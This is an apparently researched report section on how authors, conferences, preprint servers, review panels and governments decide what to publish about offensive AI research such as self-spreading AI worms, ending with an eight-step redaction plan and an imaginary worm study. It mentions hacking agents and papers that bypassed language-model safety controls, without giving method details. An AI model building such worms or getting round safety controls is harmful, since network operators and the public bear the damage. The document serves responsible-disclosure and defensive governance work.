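The case for letting authors decide is that they understand the work, can act at once and can still change the experiment. Their record is not encouraging, however. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computers. Authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the work in 57% of the papers, but reported a concrete step to prevent misuse in only 15%. They released their code in 39% of cases, withheld or restricted it for security reasons in 7%, and did not mention whether it was available in 43%. In 91% of the papers, they described how they had protected their own experiment. Some authors may have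 taken precautions they didn't report, but most seem to have thought more about keeping their own experiments safe than about preventing others from misusing the work.

A university can set conditions before the work starts and control who has access to the code, but its weakness is a lack of relevant expertise. Most universities have an institutional review board (IRB), which protects people who take part in research. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, tells authors that IRB approval is not enough because these boards are not expected to understand computer security research well.

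AI companies have the expertise but a greater conflict of interest. In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected and left the company, though she and Google disagreed about whether she had resigned. The paper came out the following year. It contained criticism rather than attack methods, so the case shows how a company can use review to protect itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that alignment researchers release their code and data before publication, except where they document an information hazard. Researchers who withhold something would have to list it, give their reasons, explain how others could get access and name a condition for reconsidering the decision. This would make it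 harder for a company to keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely.

### What conferences ask for

Conferences have the advantage of reaching authors in many countries and at many kinds of institution. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix. Authors had to identify who the work might affect, describe the possible harms, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. Under the guidelines, the right choice may be to drop a project, or to finish it and keep the results private.

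USENIX Security also requires authors to share their code and data when they submit a paper. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, papers can be rejected immediately if their authors don't comply. The full instructions let authors withhold material if they explain why, for example to stop people from using an attack before defences are in place. The Toronto team could probably use this exception, but it suits a flaw that is due to be patched better than a worm with no single fix.

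NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a similar tension in its rules. Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. But every author should also provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. NeurIPS can reject a paper that breaks the code or revoke its publication.

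These powers are weaker in practice than they sound. According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers, these reviewers mainly see papers that the programme committee has flagged. They advise the committee, but it alone decides what to accept. It rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in the past it has invited those authors to revise and resubmit. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) criticises NeurIPS and other major AI conferences for not systematically assessing dual-use risks. It suggests that authors disclose foreseeable misuse and set conditions on how others may use their work. The disclosure might help reviewers, but criminals would ignore the conditions.

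All six security conferences that Happe and Cito compared reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but none requires every author to discuss misuse. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied the rules of four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. At these conferences, ethics committees only make recommendations, and the programme chairs decide. When USENIX made an ethics section compulsory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The rule made authors include the section, but two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using AI to write theirs.

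One person interviewed had seen a top conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because authors can submit to several conferences and need only one to accept. Conference review also comes after the team has built the system, and often after the public has seen it. USENIX lets authors post their papers online during review.

### Preprint servers screen for other things

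Much AI research appears first on arXiv, a preprint server whose volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly interest. Once a paper is public, it normally stays in the permanent record. arXiv made its rules stricter in 2026, and authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, now risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). A careful and accurate description of how to build a worm would not break that rule.

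Biologists' preprint servers are somewhat stricter. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them, though they differed in what they looked for. *The Story behind the Science*, a history of bioRxiv and medRxiv, describes a "do no harm" policy of declining papers that might jeopardise public health measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the two servers refused all papers that predicted treatments purely by computer, partly out of concern that they might cause a run on common medicines. A server can therefore stop a whole category of papers when it has a clear rule and a reason to act.

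AI could reduce the work of such screening. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from a two-year period for terms linked to dangerous research and found 2,361 matches. A language model scored the 1,000 most recent matches for signs of risk and flagged 232. If the other matches were similar, the model would flag about 550 papers over the two years, or roughly five a week, which a small team could read. But the scores were often inconsistent between runs, and experts did not check them on a large scale. The researchers also stress that a flag doesn't mean a paper would help anyone do harm. For AI worms, the most sensitive material may be in a code repository, which no preprint server checks.

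### Has review ever stopped a paper?

Computer science has few documented cases of outside review or advice changing or stopping a paper. The NSA's voluntary review had changed or stopped nine cryptography papers by 1984. Talks with the Canadian government influenced what the Toronto team published, though outsiders can't tell which details the team would otherwise have included. NeurIPS says it has rejected papers on ethical grounds but does not name them.

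"Hypocrite Commits" is the best-known computer security paper to have been stopped. University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project, whose software runs much of the Internet, without the project's consent. Hantke and colleagues report that a leading conference accepted the paper in 2021 and the affected developers protested. The researchers then withdrew it. The public objected after the reviewers had approved the paper, and the objection was to how the researchers had treated the developers, not to what readers might learn. There seems to be no public case of a conference rejecting an AI paper because it would help attackers. Reviewers may have privately requested changes, but future reviewers can't learn from those requests without a record of them.

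### The case for an independent panel

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests review boards that would assess, before publication, how a new system might spread to attackers. A panel independent of the researchers' institution could include experts on AI, network defence and criminal groups. These experts' mistakes would be less alike than those of similar research teams. If five members each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a release, a majority would wrongly approve it less than 1% of the time.

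A panel that reviewed work from many teams could also reduce the unilateralist's curse in a way that no single team can. It would know whether other teams had reached the same result and withheld it, and it could tell a new applicant about this without revealing the other teams' methods.

The panel's main weakness is that it has only the powers that others give it, and a team that expects a refusal can choose not to apply. Panel members may also become too cautious, because people will blame them if a paper they approved leads to a disaster but will rarely hear about a useful paper they blocked. A deadline for each decision, written reasons and a right of appeal would help limit this caution.

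A panel would still be the best judge of whether to release working code, provided that universities, companies and funders agreed in advance to follow its decisions. Authors should keep the right to publish a general warning, and governments should be able to comment within the same deadline. Like every other option short of a law, this would not bind independent hackers or uncooperative laboratories.

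### What governments can and can't do

Governments have intelligence that nobody else has, and may know that a hostile group is looking for the detail that a paper reveals. But they also have hacking programmes, and an official who asks for a deletion may be unable to explain why. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have relevant technical skill and could advise authors. However, they mainly test models, largely by agreement with the companies, and do not appear to have a public procedure for reviewing outsiders' papers or any power to block publication.

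The US Constitution strongly limits prior restraint, which is when the government stops a publication in advance. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers, citing a heavy presumption against prior restraint. A judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article in 1979, but the government could rely on the Atomic Energy Act there. No comparable law makes research on AI worms secret as soon as it is created.

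US law protects code less strongly than an article about it. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognised that the government may have reasons to regulate what code does. A year later, another appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program that defeated DVD copy protection. A US court would therefore probably be more willing to stop the release of a working worm than a paper describing one, especially if Congress had passed a law against such releases.

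Governments could also use export controls to restrict publication. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, and a 2021 European Union regulation extended export controls to intrusion software. These controls mainly target software that creates, delivers or directs intrusion software, so they might cover a worm's harness. But American rules generally exempt freely available software and technology, and fundamental research intended for publication. European rules have similar exemptions, although the Dutch dispute over the bird flu paper left their limits unclear.

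These exemptions can work against careful sharing. An American team might need a licence to send a worm's code privately to a vetted colleague abroad, even though it might not need one to post the code publicly. The exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks may not cover a scientist who only wants to repeat an experiment. A team planning vetted access across borders should therefore get legal advice before it promises anyone a copy.

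Sanctions can also limit who takes part in review. In March 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the rule affected several Chinese technology companies and caused a backlash. Researchers shut out of a conference can still post their papers online, where the conference's reviewers have no say in what the papers reveal.

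Academic freedom limits universities as well as governments. Scholars traditionally have the right to choose their research topics and publish their results, and some countries, including Germany, protect freedom of research in their constitutions. American universities also have a practical reason to defend the freedom to publish, since a project can lose the fundamental research exemption from export controls if its members accept restrictions on publishing. A university would find it easier to defend requiring approval before researchers build a self-propagating AI system than forbidding a professor to publish a finished paper.

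## What should an author do before publishing?

Authors have to prepare the decision on whether to publish, even when a panel or a funder makes it. In 2019, well before anyone had built an AI worm, AI researchers began arguing about how to do this.

### Publication norms since GPT-2

OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages because it feared the model would be used to mass-produce fake text. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August, as OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) recounts. The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* describes complaints that the secrecy was a publicity stunt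 and hurt scientists who couldn't afford to reproduce the model.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence of whether the delay helped, because other developers had released larger models in the meantime. OpenAI still finished its release schedule, to give the field a complete test case. It also found that detectors of machine-written text became more accurate when it trained them on larger models' output, so withholding a model can slow defenders too. A worm study has no obvious equivalent of a smaller model, but a team could publish its results first, its test network next and recordings of the worm's traffic last.

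Two years later, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It urged research leaders to ask about misuse while a project was still an idea. It asked authors to concentrate on the capability their own paper adds and to report how much computing power they used, partly because this shows what an attacker would need. It also asked conferences to keep their judgment of how well authors discuss the risks separate from the decision about whether a paper is too dangerous to publish, because otherwise authors would have a reason to hide the worst risks.

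*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann et al., 2023) makes three proposals for AI companies. A board drawn from the company's safety, governance and security teams would review major releases. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about who would receive what, when and why, and how the company would prevent leaks. Under "responsive release", a team would timestamp a risky finding and keep it secret until another team published something similar.

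Some of this advice has lasted. In August 2019, OpenAI predicted that staged release and sharing with partners would together become a foundation of responsible publication. Sharing with selected partners is now practiced for both the rewritten toxin sequences and AI models that are good at hacking. The advice to start early also survives, at least in written guidance. In the call for papers for its 2027 security conference, USENIX tells authors to address ethics before doing the research.

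Compulsory ethics statements have worked less well. For 2026, USENIX required authors to declare that their plans, including those for after publication, were ethical, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. For 2027, it strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, and it wants to save serious effort for work with new or substantial risks, which would include an AI worm. The Partnership on AI also suggested exploring an advisory body like the NSABB, the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, but AI still doesn't seem to have one.

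Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, from July 2026, is the closest successor to these proposals. It sets out four levels of disclosure: public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. A committee would have to approve each restriction after considering who could misuse the material, how much harm is likely, what could reduce that harm, which level fits and when to review the decision. Navaie tried the proposal's scoring system on eight published papers, but nobody seems to have tested the committee process.

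An author can follow eight steps that combine these ideas with habits from biology and software security. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and parts of it are based only on judgement.

### Step 1: Decide what not to build

An author should decide which features to leave out before writing any code, because a feature that was never built can't leak. The Toronto team left out stealth because the threat was credible without it. The same reasoning would rule out a payload that destroys files, since it would add danger without showing how a worm spreads.

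Guan and colleagues also recommend that experts review containment separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the system down. The 2024 US policy on biology research is a precedent for this kind of early planning.

### Step 2: Name a reader and a decision for each detail

Security researchers call the first half of this step stakeholder analysis, which means listing everyone the work might affect (*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, 2025). Attackers belong on the list, but only 17 of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined included them. Guan and colleagues listed themselves, the public and other researchers, but not the network operators who would have to stop a worm.

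The author then writes a sentence for each detail saying who needs it and why, such as "an operator needs the spread rate to set a deadline for isolating machines". If nobody can write that sentence, the author should consider removing the detail. No field appears to require this step, so it rests on judgement alone. It may also be too strict about details that help scientists in ways nobody can yet foresee, so "a scientist needs this to check the result" should count as a good reason.

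### Step 3: Sort details by uplift and defensive need

Each detail now has a rating for uplift and a rating for how much worse defenders would do without it. Uplift is measured against what is already in print, as the Partnership on AI's advice and the formula for expected harm both require. Authors can publish any detail with little uplift. They should withhold high-uplift details that few defenders need, and consider vetted access to them when particular defenders can't do without them. What counts as little or high uplift is again a matter of judgement.

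The ratings will become outdated as AI improves. Only two of the 54 papers said that better models would make their systems easier to misuse. A team can test its redactions by running a capable model on the team's own computers and asking it to fill the gaps in the redacted draft. If the answers closely match the full text, the team has to cut more or admit that the redaction protects little.

### Step 4: Ask someone who is free to say no

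A reviewer needs to see the full text, understand attackers, and not depend on the authors for work or promotion. Wasil and colleagues admit that members of a company's board might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their managers wanted to publish. Navaie's committee is more independent because it includes a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and at least one outside expert, as well as the lead researcher. All of them sign a public record of the decision.

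Navaie's committee meets only when authors want to withhold something, so a team that wanted to print its worm's code would never go before it. Authors should need approval to release working attack code, not to withhold it. Until an independent panel exists, a team could choose two outside experts and promise in writing, before hearing their verdict, to follow it.

### Step 5: Warn those who can act

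Before publishing, an author should report any new flaw that the worm finds in a product to the product's developer, as in coordinated disclosure. An author who bypassed a language model's safety controls should also tell the model's developer, which authors often forget to do. Nine of the 54 papers bypassed such controls, and none reported telling the developer. Even the developer of an open-weight model can use the information to strengthen the next version.

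Authors can't warn every network operator privately, but they can brief national computer emergency response teams a few weeks before publication and tell them which traces of self-propagating AI to look for.

### Step 6: Choose a form of release for each item

Navaie's four levels can apply to parts of a study as well as to the whole. A team might publish its results, redact the design, share traffic recordings with vetted engineers and delay releasing the test network until the team has finished checking it. Every delay should end on a set date or after a specific event.

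Under responsive release, withheld details are published when another team publishes its work. In an early version of the idea, Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it. Automatically releasing details about a worm would be risky, because the other team may also have redacted its paper, and the two papers together could supply what each left out. Another team's publication should instead prompt a new review.

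### Step 7: Explain the gaps

An author can write a short statement that lists the kinds of material left out, why each was left out, whether the conclusions depend on it, who has checked the full version and how to apply for access. METR's reviews of redacted safety reports and California's law on such reports are both models for this statement. Navaie would add the date of the next review and a right of appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

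When USENIX lets authors withhold code and data from the public, it still asks them to give the material to reviewers if at all possible, through anonymous links that don't track who opens them. Such links protect reviewers' anonymity, but they are a poor way to share a worm because the team would never know who had downloaded it. Before submitting, authors should ask the conference chairs whether reviewers could watch a run on an isolated network instead.

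### Step 8: Plan for reporters, leaks and later release

Reporters will ask about whatever the paper leaves out. The team should agree beforehand which questions not to answer, and put the main limitations near the top of the press release. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports advice to involve legal and communications staff early, but the rest of this press plan is based on judgement.

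Each additional person with the full version makes a leak more likely, so the team should give it to few people, record who they are, and decide who will alert the authorities if it leaks. Wasil and colleagues warn that trying to hide information after its release can make things worse, so the response to a leak should focus on helping defenders.

On the review date, the team checks what others have published, whether defences have improved and whether newer models can work out the details the paper withheld. Someone with a permanent job should be responsible for the review, since the student who wrote the code will probably have left by then.

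### An imaginary worm study

Suppose a university team has built a worm that runs a small open-weight model, and has tested it on 40 isolated machines. The worm exploits old, public flaws and cannot hide itself. Anyone can read the open items in the table, vetted people can get the restricted items under an agreement, and only the team has access to the withheld items.

| Content | Decision | Reason |
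|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Open | Legislators and company boards need to know about the threat, and earlier papers have already shown that it exists |
| Spread rate | Open | Operators can plan with it, and it doesn't help anyone build a worm |
| Test conditions | Open | Readers need them to judge how hard the test was |
| Observable traces | Open | Operators can start looking for them, although the author of a later worm may try to avoid them |
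| Model used | Restricted | AI evaluators and the model's developer need the name, while other readers can manage with its approximate size |
| Harness design | Restricted | AI evaluators need it to build fair tests, but it may be the piece that attackers lack |
| Prompts | Withheld | They are part of the working system, and few defenders need the exact wording |
| Code | Withheld | It would save an attacker the most work, and engineers can send in their defences for the team to test |

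Careful reviewers would disagree about whether to print the model's name. One could argue that sceptics need it to judge how much of the result came from the model, and that attackers could find a suitable model without it by trial and error. Another could reply that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the name would direct attackers to a tool that will always be available.

How much a model's name helps an attacker depends on how many models would work. Suppose an attacker has twelve plausible candidates and needs a week to test each. If only one works, finding it takes 6.5 weeks on average. If four work, finding the first takes 2.6 weeks, so knowing the name saves much less time. The imaginary team has tried only one model and can't tell which case applies, so it restricts the name for now. It can publish the name later if further tests show that several models work.

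### Common mistakes

Some authors redact details that are already public. Removing the name of a famous old flaw slows down honest readers, adds no security, and makes the other redactions look arbitrary. Before cutting a detail, a team should check whether it is already public by searching earlier papers and its own talks, theses and grant summaries. For example, if a team member named the model at a workshop last spring, removing the name from the paper won't hide it.

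Authors can easily remove a detail from one place and leave it in another. Six of the papers that Happe and Cito examined did not release their full code but printed offensive prompts. Details can also survive in a figure label, an appendix, the spreadsheet behind a chart or the history of a code repository. USENIX tells authors to check that history for names that would identify them, and the same check can catch withheld material. Readers may still be able to copy text that is covered by a black box in a PDF. Preprint servers usually keep earlier versions of a paper, so authors need to finish redacting before the first upload. Releasing only a compiled program offers little protection, because language models can turn it back into source code, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out.

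Blacking out one paragraph in an otherwise complete description of a method can show an attacker where to concentrate. Authors can instead rewrite the whole passage in more general terms and list the omissions together elsewhere. Readers then can't see exactly where the gaps fall, so the outside reviewers should have a copy that marks each one.

An ethics section can also help attackers. The Partnership on AI warned that a list of possible misuses could serve as a "roadmap" for attackers, and suggested showing the riskiest parts to reviewers but removing them before publication.
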